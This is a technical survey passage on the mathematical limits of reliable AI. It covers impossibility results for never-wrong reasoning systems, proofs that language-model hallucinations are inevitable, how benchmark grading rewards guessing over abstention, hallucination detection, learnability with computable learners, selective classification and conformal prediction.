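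The "I don't know" function turns the demand that a proposed system never be wrong into the concrete question of which inputs a program can confirm as safe to answer. The mathematics is the classical theory of semi-decidable sets under a new name. Bastounis and colleagues write that today's AI lacks such a function and cannot be trustworthy until it implicitly computes one. But every never-wrong system has such a function by definition, even a system that always abstains, so it is not a component that engineers could add. Chatbots lack a proof that they are right whenever they answer, and saying "I don't know" more often may reduce their errors but does not provide that proof.

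The guarantee also depends on valid questions. A sentence might contain a program that never returns a fraction, or one whose fractions don't converge to any number. No program can detect all such sentences, so the system has to rely on the user to supply valid programs.

### Checkers that use random numbers

Instead of abstaining, a system can answer every question and let a second program, the checker, flag the wrong answers. Part III concerns such checkers, and its proof changes the program P only slightly. P now waits until both the system and the checker have finished. If the checker accepts the answer, P shifts one rate so that the answer becomes wrong. If the checker rejects it, P keeps returning ½ forever, so the question describes a tie. Every plausible answer to a tie is correct, so the rejection is wrong. Giving the checker a true solution does not remove the problem, because a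 tie has several correct answers, including both (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4).

Random choices do not overcome this limit. Suppose a randomised checker gives the right verdict with probability above ½ on every sentence in some collection. A program without randomness can then find the right verdict for each of these sentences:

1. For t = 1, 2, 3, …, run the checker on all 2ᵗ possible sequences of t coin flips.
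2. Add up the probabilities of the sequences that lead to each verdict.
3. Stop when one verdict has a total above ½, and return it.

Only the right verdict's probability can pass ½, and it eventually does. In MATLAB, this conversion adds at most 1,800 characters to the checker. The converted checker can take an enormous amount of time to run, since each further coin flip doubles the number of sequences. Because no program without randomness is right on all sentences, no randomised checker can give the right verdict with probability above ½ on all of them.

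For randomised algorithms that solve linear programs and may run forever, the corresponding limit was ⅔. It was higher because linear programs with ties have several correct answers, but a checker's answer has only one correct value.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system on a par with human intelligence, cannot be "almost sure". It either knows with certainty that it is correct or does no better than a coin flip. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which establishes only that every randomised checker has some sentence on which it is right with probability at most ½, though it may do much better on others. That probability also comes only from the checker's own random choices, with the sentence held fixed. The theorem therefore allows a checker that is right on 99% of the questions people actually ask, which many users would call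 almost sure.

### Correct answers without a proof

In part IV, explaining an answer means proving it correct from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. This is much narrower than the usual sense of explanation in explainable AI, which is about why a network produced a certain output.

We can build an example from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let a₁ be ½. To approximate a₂ to within 2⁻ⁿ, a program checks the first n proofs in a list of all proofs from the axioms. It returns ½ − 4⁻ᵗ if proof number t derives a contradiction, and ½ if none does. If the axioms are consistent, a₂ is also ½ and the midpoint (0.2, 0.2) is a correct answer. But the midpoint is correct only if a₁ = a₂, which requires the axioms to be consistent. By Gödel's theorem, consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the midpoint is correct.

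A careful system could avoid this difficulty by returning (0.4, 0), which is provably correct because a₂ is never larger than a₁. But for some questions, no answer is provably correct. If the axioms proved some answer correct for every question, a system could search through all proofs until it found one showing that an answer to the given question is correct, and return that answer. It would always stop, and if the axioms are consistent, it would never be wrong, because a finite calculation refutes any wrong answer. By Part II, no such system exists.

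Bastounis and colleagues prove their version by a similar search, assuming that the axioms never prove that a program stops when it actually runs forever. Their system returns the midpoint for one chosen description of the tie. It is right only because its programmer stored that answer, and it cannot determine that the description refers to a tie. The time-limited system avoids this problem because each of its answers comes with two non-overlapping intervals that prove the answer is correct.

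### From arithmetic questions to general intelligence

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paradox applies to any AGI. Such a system must pass the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their written answers. Since people reason consistently about basic arithmetic, the system must too.

The argument is weakest where it moves from everyday consistency to the formal definition. People give the same answer when a question about Lisa and John changes its word order, but they do not reliably answer correctly when arbitrary programs replace the numbers. A person who received the question Q would probably say "I don't know". A machine that imitates people could do the same, and part V shows that it would not have to make any mistakes. The paradox therefore limits only systems that always give an answer.

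The paradox applies only to systems that accept questions of any length. If a system accepts only questions up to some fixed length, there are finitely many of them, and a finite table can answer them all correctly. No program can produce this table for every length, because that program could answer every question. To show that an AGI must accept questions of any length, Bastounis and colleagues imagine asking for the last digit of the string 00…01. A person who sees the string in a window with a scrollbar can answer however long it is, so a machine that rejected long questions would fail the test.

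This shows at most that a system should not reject a question merely because it is long. The person looks only at the end of the string, and a program that remembers only the latest digit can also answer. Neither fact implies that a person or machine can handle every long question, especially one that requires simulating a huge program.

The bound on the length of the failing questions is a better reply for real machines, because a machine with enough storage for the system has roughly enough for a question that defeats it. For a small program, this is a practical demonstration. But a neural network with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, and the guaranteed failing question would be about as long. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the question needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, which they expect to be tiny, but a large neural network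 may not have such a separable part. The researchers also expect failures on much shorter questions, though the theorem does not guarantee them.

The failing questions are artificial in another way. The two rates in Q differ by 4⁻ᵗ, where t is the number of steps the system takes to answer. If it takes only 100 steps, the difference is below 10⁻⁶⁰. As in the earlier linear program, the wrong end then has the same total and almost satisfies the equation, so the error would be harmless in a treatment plan.

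The paper also reports demonstrations with chatbots from 2024. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced each solved one version of the treatment problem and gave a wrong answer to another. They also failed to judge whether a different proposed answer was correct, even after solving the problem themselves and seeing a correct solution. Claude had the same successes and failures on slightly modified questions. These are selected examples without success rates, so they give little evidence of how often the chatbots failed, even in 2024. They are also not instances of the theorem, because a short program can solve ordinary versions of the treatment problem exactly.

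Bastounis and colleagues suggest connecting a chatbot to the time-limited program and having it call the program whenever the prompt identifies a question as part of the treatment family. Similar programs could cover other families of questions, and each program's answers would be provably correct within its family. The chatbot would still have to pass the right numbers to the program and report the result accurately, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would do either.

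## Language models that always answer, and the detection of their errors

A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and a chatbot is a language model trained to respond to questions. A chatbot answers every question unless its training or instructions lead it to abstain, and some of its answers are plausible but false, which are called hallucinations. Text consists of symbols from a finite alphabet, so a program receives every question exactly, and the obstacles that come from approximating real numbers do not arise. The impossibility proofs for language models instead use a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem.

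### Building a truth that the model gets wrong

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that stops on every input and returns text. A *truth function* f assigns each question its single correct answer. The model is trained on pairs of questions and correct answers. It hallucinates if, however many pairs it has been trained on, its answer to some question still differs from f's.

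We can defeat a single training procedure by listing all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂, … and constructing f one question at a time.

1. Ask the untrained model s₀, and let f(s₀) be any answer other than the one it gives.
2. Train the model on the pair (s₀, f(s₀)), ask it s₁, and again let f(s₁) be a different answer.
3. Continue in the same way. After training on the first n pairs, ask sₙ and let f(sₙ) differ from the reply.

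Whenever training stops, the model gets the next question on the list wrong. A program can carry out these steps, so f is computable and some program answers every question correctly. But the training procedure never produces such a program, which makes this a Type 2 failure.

To show that many models all make errors on the same function f, Xu and colleagues use a table with a row for each model at each stage of training and a column for each question. If f differs from the diagonal entry in every column, each row contains at least one error. They also prove a stronger version, in which f(sₙ) differs from the answers to sₙ in all rows up to row n, so each model is wrong on all but finitely many questions.

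The table requires a program that can list the models. Such a list exists for models whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, and Xu and colleagues place all current language models in this group. No polynomial-time program can compute the resulting f. Writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet is a simpler example of a task that takes too long. For n = 40 there are more than a trillion strings.

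No program can list exactly the programs that always stop, because the same construction would produce an always-stopping program missing from the list. For computable models in general, the truth function of Xu and colleagues therefore depends on the model. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that a single truth function makes every computable model wrong infinitely often. That function cannot be computable, because a program for it would be a model that is always right.

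### What the diagonal argument assumes

In the proof, the correct answers are chosen to contradict the model. Xu and colleagues give the example of learning an order, such as a ranking of films. Suppose a model has learned from examples how some films rank and must now compare two new ones. The examples are consistent with either order, so whatever the model answers, one ranking that fits them makes the answer wrong and another makes it right. Real facts do not depend on the model's answers in this way. Xu and colleagues nevertheless told Scientific American, for *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, that every language model has a part of the real world it cannot learn. Their theorem establishes only that there is a truth function the model gets wrong, and this function may not describe anything that anyone would ask about.

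The argument also requires an unlimited number of questions, as the Consistent Reasoning Paradox does, because a finite table could answer all questions up to a fixed length.

Finally, the model has to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always declines never hallucinates, but they hold that a model that answers any question outside its training data hallucinates in some "formal world", meaning for some choice of f. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample, a system that answers some questions from a database of known answers, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, even though it can add numbers it has never seen. The two positions are compatible, because the system gets 3 + 8 wrong only in a formal world where 3 + 8 is not 11, but the counterexample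 is the relevant one for a user who cares about actual arithmetic.

The database and the calculator also give the system information beyond examples of questions and answers. Xu and colleagues agree that their theorem does not apply to models with such aids, but consider it an open problem whether the aids can cover enough of the real world. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, extends the diagonal argument to models that make random choices. It too proposes ways around the argument, including one based on retrieving information.

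### Infinitely many errors with a small total probability

The theorems do not determine how often a user would encounter an error. Suppose users ask question i with probability 2⁻ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all others incorrectly fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that the next question is one of them is 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

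Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make a model's probability of error as small as we like, for any truth function, computable or not, and any probability distribution over questions. Given enough correct training pairs drawn from that distribution, an algorithm produces such a model with a probability as close to 1 as we like. The algorithm in the proof memorises the pairs and returns an empty text for any other question. In the example, five million random pairs include all of the first 20 questions with a probability above 99%.

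For realistic text, the memoriser would need an impractical amount of data. With an alphabet of 27 characters, there are more than 4 × 10²⁸ possible questions of up to 20 characters, and if all were equally likely, the memoriser would have to see nearly all of them. Suzuki and colleagues show that without assumptions about the truth, no other algorithm does much better in the worst case. The amount needed also depends on how long the questions tend to be, so someone who knows nothing about their length cannot calculate in advance how many pairs are enough.

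Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, they are caused by the data or the algorithm, not by the diagonal argument. They are right that the argument cannot explain a high error rate on ordinary questions. But their positive result offers little practical reassurance because of the data it requires. It also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as the training data contain, so it gives no protection against someone who searches for the model's failures.

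The memoriser makes errors only because its empty replies count as wrong. If it said "I don't know" instead and users accepted that as an abstention, it would never give a false answer, given correct training data.

### Why training on text produces errors

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations statistically, by comparing the task of producing true statements with that of recognising them. Developers first train a *base model* to match the probabilities of texts in a large collection, and this leads to errors even if every statement in the collection is true.

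Suppose there are V valid statements and E false ones, and let the base model act as a judge that accepts a statement if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/E. Test the judge on an even mixture of statements drawn from the training distribution and falsehoods chosen at random, and let m be the share it misjudges. Then

probability that the model produces a falsehood ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

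The number δ measures *calibration*. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in the training distribution.

The inequality has a short proof. Twice m is the share of falsehoods that the judge accepts plus the share of training statements that it rejects. Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/E, so the model produces accepted falsehoods at least as often as the judge accepts random ones. If the judge rejects, say, 30% of training statements, a calibrated model puts about 30% of its probability on rejected statements. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E, and the rest is on falsehoods.

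Ordinary training makes δ small, because otherwise rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would reduce the loss. V/E is also small for a fact such as a person's birthday, because 364 dates are wrong. The remaining term, m, is large for facts that follow no pattern.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the training data. If 20% of the birthday statements in the data concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people not yet mentioned. A calibrated model assigns about that much probability to birthdays absent from its training data, but it cannot determine those dates from the data, so we should expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Unlike the diagonal argument, this estimate gives an error frequency. It is also compatible with the theorem of Suzuki and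 colleagues. As the data grow, fewer and fewer facts appear only once.

The inequality also means that a model that never errs must have a large δ whenever m is large. One example is a model that always says "I don't know", which matches the training text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucinations as inevitable only for base models. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of this work, says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Developers train base models further before release, partly to reduce false answers, so the remaining question is why models still guess so often.

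### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance, for example, earns an average of 0.1 points, while abstaining earns none.

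Now subtract c points for a wrong answer. The guess earns 0.1 − 0.9c on average, which is zero for c = 1/9. Any larger penalty makes "I don't know" the better choice. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes an answer worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives 2, but its formula gives 3; a penalty of 2 belongs to t = ⅔.)

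Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and one abstains on the other 40 while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right, the guesser wins by 64 points to 60 when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 1/9 point per wrong answer they tie, and with a penalty of 1 point the guesser drops to 28.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below an answer with errors. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to these established tests and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions, so that a model can adjust to it. They think a separate test for hallucinations would not help much as long as the tests that dominate the rankings reward guessing.

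The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how much of the guessing in released models comes from the tests. That depends on how strongly developers optimise for them. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites some evidence that training for correct answers discourages abstention. In AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models.

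Ravikumar wants tests to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately and to publish rankings for a range of penalties. He also wants them to include questions that a model cannot answer, such as the current time in a town when it has no access to a clock, and to report how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To show the effect of penalties, he re-scores published results for 2024 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

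| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 75.0% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second for correct answers but last under both penalties. Claude 3 Sonnet, which gives far fewer correct answers, ranks first among the models when the penalty is 2. A system that always abstains would score higher than every model in both columns, so the scores are informative only alongside the abstention rates.

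Ravikumar goes further and calls this reform necessary for closing the gap that the Consistent Reasoning Paradox identifies. The theorem does not support that claim, because it allows a never-wrong system with a time limit to exist whatever grading people use. Ravikumar also concedes that current models do not reason consistently in the theorem's sense, and that developers have improved abstention through further training without changing the tests.

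### Error and abstention rates in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across several fields, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. According to Ravikumar, only three of 36 models scored above zero in the 2025 paper that introduced it. The website Live in the Future reports second-hand results for three models from 2026, including GPT-5.5, which answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate must be a share of the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. On this reading, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and left about 6% unanswered. It would score about 20 points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, and about −17 with a penalty of 2.

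The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore avoided giving a wrong answer on nearly two thirds of the questions it did not get right. The impossibility theorems apply equally to all three models, so this difference must come from how the companies trained and configured them.

A model's abstention rate also depends on the instructions in its prompt. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that puts all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain. The code is published as *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*.

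Such measurements can show how often a model guesses on questions like those in the test, and whether a change in training or instructions reduces the guessing. They cannot confirm or refute the theorems. A test has finitely many questions with fixed answers, and a lookup table could answer them all correctly, so a high error rate is no evidence that the errors are unavoidable. A perfect score would not contradict the theorems either, because the guaranteed failures may occur on questions outside the test.

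### Detecting false statements from examples

If a model keeps guessing, a second program might at least detect that the model produces falsehoods. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is possible. Its detector has to determine whether a model ever produces a false statement, whereas the checkers in the Consistent Reasoning Paradox judge single answers.

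The detector has a list of candidate sets L₁, L₂, L₃, …, one of which, K, contains exactly the true statements. It receives the members of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions. It can also check whether the model produces a given statement and whether a given candidate set contains it. After each step it guesses whether all the model's statements are true. It succeeds *in the limit* if all its guesses are right from some step on, even if it never detects that it has reached that step.

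Detecting a model's errors is impossible in the following example. A street has houses numbered 1 to N for some N, or goes on forever. For every n, a model asserts "this street has a house with number n". Suppose some detector succeeds for every possible street.

1. Show it house 1 again and again. This is a complete list for a street with one house, so at some point the detector must report that the model produces falsehoods.
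2. Then show it house 2 again and again, until it reports falsehoods once more, as it must for a street with two houses.
3. Continue with house 3, house 4 and so on.

The whole sequence eventually includes every house number, so it is a valid list for the endless street, where everything the model asserts is true. Yet the detector reports falsehoods infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds however much computing power the detector has. The detector fails for lack of information, because true statements alone never reveal where the street ends.

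Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection in the limit is possible for exactly those lists of candidates from which a learner can *identify* K in the limit, meaning that from some step on it always names K. Each ability yields the other:

- A detector can use an identifying learner by taking the learner's current guess for K and searching ever more statements for one that the model produces and the guess excludes.
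- A learner can use a detector by treating each candidate set as if it were a model's output. It discards candidates that lack a true statement it has already seen, as well as those in which the detector reports falsehoods. It then names the first candidate left on the list, which is eventually K.

Dana Angluin characterised the identifiable lists in 1980, and few lists meet her condition. (The example in the paper, the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, does meet it, contrary to what the paper says. The smallest number seen so far eventually identifies the set.)

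The task becomes possible for every list of candidates if the detector receives all statements, true and false, with correct labels. It reports falsehoods as soon as the model produces a statement labelled false, and none until then. In the street example, the label "false" on the first missing house is enough. As with other semi-decidable problems, a report of falsehoods is final, but a report of none may always need revising later.

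Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, in which people mark bad answers. The support is limited because the detector does not generalise from the labels. It detects an error only once someone has labelled one of the model's own false statements. This is guaranteed to happen only because every statement eventually receives a label, and there is no bound on how long it takes. We also already know that today's language models sometimes produce falsehoods, so it would be more useful to detect whether the proportion of false statements exceeds a given threshold. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether that is easier.

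## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Most guarantees in machine learning allow for rare errors, and it matters where the randomness comes from. It can come from the algorithm's random choices on a fixed input, as in a randomised algorithm, or from the input itself, as in an average-case guarantee.

Coin flips are of little use for the zero test, as with the tied linear program, because no randomised zero test that always stops is right with probability above ½ on every number. Random inputs help far more. If we draw a number uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1, a program without coin flips that guesses "zero" when a thousand approximations are all compatible with zero errs with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁹.

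The limits on randomised checkers use probabilities over the checker's coin flips, so they hold on the worst input, however rare it is. A guarantee for random inputs depends on their distribution. If half of the inputs were 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, the program above would be wrong half of the time. For any given distribution, the program can make errors as rare as we like by reading enough approximations, but no fixed number of approximations is enough for all distributions.

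### Probably approximately correct learning

A user rarely knows the distribution. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, therefore requires one guarantee for all distributions. A *hypothesis class* H is a set of rules that label each input 0 or 1. A learner receives m labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and returns a rule h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a further example from D. The learner PAC learns H if for every ε and δ above 0 there is a number m such that, given m or more examples from any distribution D,

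error of h ≤ (lowest error possible in H) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The allowance δ is for samples that happen to be unrepresentative, and ε is for inputs too rare to show up in the sample.

Whether a class is learnable depends on its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules produce every possible labelling of the set, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, threshold rules label x as 1 if x ≥ t and as 0 otherwise. They shatter any single input, but no threshold labels the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1.

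Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for learning under every distribution. If H shatters arbitrarily large sets, a learner cannot infer the labels of half the inputs in such a set from the labels of the other half. If the VC dimension is finite, the learner only has to return a rule in H with the fewest errors on the examples.

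### When the learner has to be a program

This theorem treats a learner as a mathematical function, which need not be computable. In *On Learnability with Computable Learners*, Agarwal, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2020) require the learner to be a program that always stops and returns a program for the rule it has chosen. Under this requirement, a finite VC dimension is no longer enough for learnability. The inputs in the examples below are whole numbers, which a program receives exactly, so no approximation is involved.

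In one example from their paper, each program i has a rule hᵢ that labels 2i as 1, labels 2i + 1 as 1 if program i halts when given its own number as input, and labels everything else as 0. The class of these rules has VC dimension 1. Suppose a computable learner always returns a rule from this class.

1. For ε = δ = ½, some number m of examples is enough for every distribution. Give the learner m copies of the example (2i, 1).
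2. Only hᵢ labels 2i correctly, and every other rule has error 1, so the learner must return hᵢ.
3. Run the returned program on 2i + 1. Its output shows whether program i halts, which no program can determine for every i.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may return rules from outside the class. It can then choose among all rules that label at most two numbers with 1, so it doesn't have to determine whether program i halts.

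*On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) proves that even these less restricted learners fail on another class. This class has one rule hₛ for each time limit s, which labels x with 1 if program x halts on its own number within s steps. As s grows, labels change only from 0 to 1, in the order the programs halt. If x halts before y, no rule labels y with 1 and x with 0, so the VC dimension is again 1.

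*Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) proves that a class has a computable learner, possibly one that returns rules from outside the class, exactly when its *effective VC dimension* is finite. A class has VC dimension at most k if every k + 1 inputs have a forbidden labelling, meaning one that no rule in the class produces. Its effective VC dimension is at most k if a program can find a forbidden labelling for any k + 1 inputs.

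Sterkenburg had already proved that a computable learner can be turned into a program that finds forbidden labellings, which no rule in H produces. Suppose the learner needs m examples for ε = δ = 0.1, and take any 2m inputs. A sample of m examples leaves at least half of the inputs unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the learner mislabels half of the unseen inputs, so for some labelling its error, averaged over samples, is at least ¼. A program can find that labelling by running the learner on every sample. If a rule in H produced it, the average error would be at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which is less than ¼, so the labelling is forbidden.

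Conversely, suppose a program finds forbidden labellings for any k + 1 inputs. Let M be the largest number in the sample. The learner lists all labellings of the numbers from 0 to M that avoid the forbidden ones, picks one with the fewest errors on the sample, and labels all larger numbers 0. Every rule in H agrees with some labelling on the list, so the learner fits the sample at least as well as the best rule in H. The rules it can return have VC dimension at most k + 1, so a good fit carries over to new examples.

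Sterkenburg's class has no such finder. Suppose a program W returned a forbidden labelling for any two inputs. We can write two programs, numbered x and y, that each run W on the pair (x, y), halt if W labels their own number 1, and run forever otherwise. The programs can refer to their own numbers through the same kind of self-reference as the question that defeats a system which always answers. For a large enough s, the rule hₛ produces exactly the labelling that W returned, contradicting the claim that it is forbidden. The same construction works for any number of inputs, so the effective VC dimension is infinite.

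This failure depends on allowing arbitrary data. If we knew that some rule in Sterkenburg's class fitted all the examples, a program could try s = 1, 2, 3, … until hₛ fitted the sample, but without that knowledge the search may never end.

*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (2024) notes that computability also separates notions of learning that coincide in the classical theory. For example, Delle Rose and colleagues construct a class with a computable learner that always returns rules from the class, but for which no program can calculate how many examples such a learner needs. For each k, the class has rules for labelling a block of k numbers. It always includes rules that label all but one of these numbers with 1, but it includes a rule that labels all of them with 1 only if program k halts. With an error tolerance larger than 1/k, the learner can return a rule that leaves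 one number out. With a smaller tolerance, it needs the complete rule if there is one, so a program that could calculate a sufficient number of examples could also determine whether program k halts. A user of this learner has a valid guarantee but no general way to calculate when it takes effect. If learners may return rules from outside the class, however, some computable learner always has a computable sample size.

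All these classes have the halting problem built into them, but classes used in practice can behave much better. One example is the class of ReLU networks with a fixed architecture that label an input by whether the output is positive. This class has finite VC dimension, and if all the data are exact fractions, a program can use Alfred Tarski's method for deciding systems of polynomial inequalities to find weights with the fewest errors on the sample. A computable learner with a full PAC guarantee therefore exists, though it would be far too slow to use. This does not conflict with the impossibility of recovering a hidden network exactly from approximate data, because here the data are exact and the learner may make a small error.

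### Learners that never err when they answer

A PAC guarantee does not identify the inputs that the learned rule gets wrong. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) therefore allow the answer "I don't know". They call a learner *reliable* if the program it returns is never wrong when it answers yes or no. The learner is also *probably almost always useful* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The program's yes and no answers are therefore correct even if an unlucky sample makes it abstain more often.

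Thresholds on a line are the simplest case. Suppose the largest example labelled 0 is at 2.9 and the smallest example labelled 1 is at 3.2. The true threshold lies between them, so the learner labels everything up to 2.9 as 0 and everything from 3.2 as 1, and abstains in between.

The gap is usually narrow. After m examples, a new input can fall into the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every earlier example on its side. At most two of the m + 1 inputs can be the nearest on their side, and each input is equally likely to be the last one drawn. The new input therefore falls into the gap with probability at most 2/(m + 1), which is 2% for 99 examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the gap contains more than 2% of the distribution is below 1 in 10,000.

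The method also works with approximated real numbers. A program cannot decide whether x is exactly 2.9 or slightly more, but it can approximate x to within 0.001. It then answers 0 if the approximation is below 2.899, answers 1 if it is above 3.201, and otherwise abstains. The program always stops and never gives a wrong answer. The jump at the threshold is not a problem because the program does not have to answer there.

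El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study this approach for arbitrary classes. Their learner keeps all the rules in H that fit the examples and answers only where these rules agree. No never-wrong learner can answer more often, because if two of the remaining rules disagree on an input, either could be the true one. The *coverage* is the probability that the learner answers. For a class of N rules, with probability at least 1 − δ,

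coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For N = 1,000 rules, m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the coverage is at least 93%. An ordinary learner that returns any rule fitting the same examples has an error of at most (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m, or about 0.12%. So avoiding errors on about one input in a thousand may mean abstaining on up to 7% of inputs.

For some classes, this much abstention is unavoidable, up to a constant factor. If each rule in a class labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0, a learner that has seen only zeros must abstain on almost every unseen input, even though always answering 0 would be wrong on only one.

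With infinitely many rules, the coverage can be zero. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the rules are straight lines in the plane and the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each class. The tangent at any new input has the rest of its own arc on one side and the whole opposite arc on the other. Shifting the tangent slightly can give a line that fits all the examples but misclassifies the new input, while another line that fits them classifies it correctly. The never-wrong learner therefore has to abstain on every new input, however many examples it has seen. An ordinary learner that picks any line fitting 10,000 examples errs on at most about 1% of inputs, with probability at least 99%.

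The arcs are a worst case. If the inputs come from a mixture of finitely many normal distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that coverage approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. The learner can also decide quickly whether to abstain. It adds the new input to the examples, once with each label, and tests each time whether a line (or a plane, in higher dimensions) still separates the classes. If one does in both cases, the learner abstains.

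Rivest and Sloan's method handles more complicated rules, such as the US tax definition of a dependent, with the help of a teacher. The teacher breaks the definition into steps, each of which combines two earlier conditions with "and" or "or". For each step, the learner lists every candidate formula that fits the examples, and the list is short enough to check quickly. The learner uses an earlier condition only when all its candidates agree.

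These guarantees require that the true rule belong to the class and that every label be correct. A single mislabelled example can eliminate the true rule and make the learner give wrong answers instead of abstaining. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, drop these assumptions and show that, under a condition on the distribution, a learner can match the best rule in the class wherever it answers. It abstains on a smaller share of inputs as the data grow. But the best rule may make errors, so the learner can make them too. Their strategy also requires finding a rule with the fewest training errors, which is often computationally hard.

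### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, attaches an error margin to the output of any existing model, good or bad. Suppose a model estimates the diameter of tumours from scans, and we check it on nine patients whose scans were not used in training. In increasing order, its errors are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.4 mm. For n such calibration cases and a tolerated failure rate α, the margin q is the k-th smallest error, where

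k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For n = 9 and α = 0.2, k is 8 and the margin is 2.0 mm. If the model estimates 14 mm for the next patient, the prediction is the interval from 12 to 16 mm. The method guarantees that

P(the true value lies in the predicted interval) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof uses the same counting argument as the one for the gap between thresholds. It assumes that the ten patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, as with independent draws from one distribution. The tenth error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in that case it is at most q. For α = 0.05, k would be 10, so nine patients are too few for a finite margin with a 95% guarantee.

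A digital computer can carry out this procedure and the guarantee still holds. The k-th smallest of n real numbers is a computable function of those numbers because we can build it from minima and maxima. Rounding the interval outwards cannot lower the probability that it contains the true value.

However, the 80% is an average over all calibration samples and all patients. With nine calibration cases, there is a 7% chance that the resulting margin covers fewer than 60% of future patients, and more cases reduce this variation. Averaging over patients is a more serious limitation. If 90% of patients are adults and 10% are children, a method that is right for every adult and wrong for every child has 90% coverage. That figure would mislead a doctor treating a child. Calibrating separately on children solves this problem, but not the general one. When inputs vary continuously, no calibration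 case is identical to the new input, and the model might behave differently on that input without the data showing it. So no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input under every distribution, unless its predictions are too wide to be useful.

If a system abstains on uncertain cases, the error rate among its answers can exceed α. In classification, the prediction is a set of labels, and a system might answer only when the set has a single label. Suppose α is 10%, the sets contain the true label for 900 of 1,000 inputs, and 500 of the sets have a single label. If all 100 misses are among those 500, 20% of the answers are wrong.

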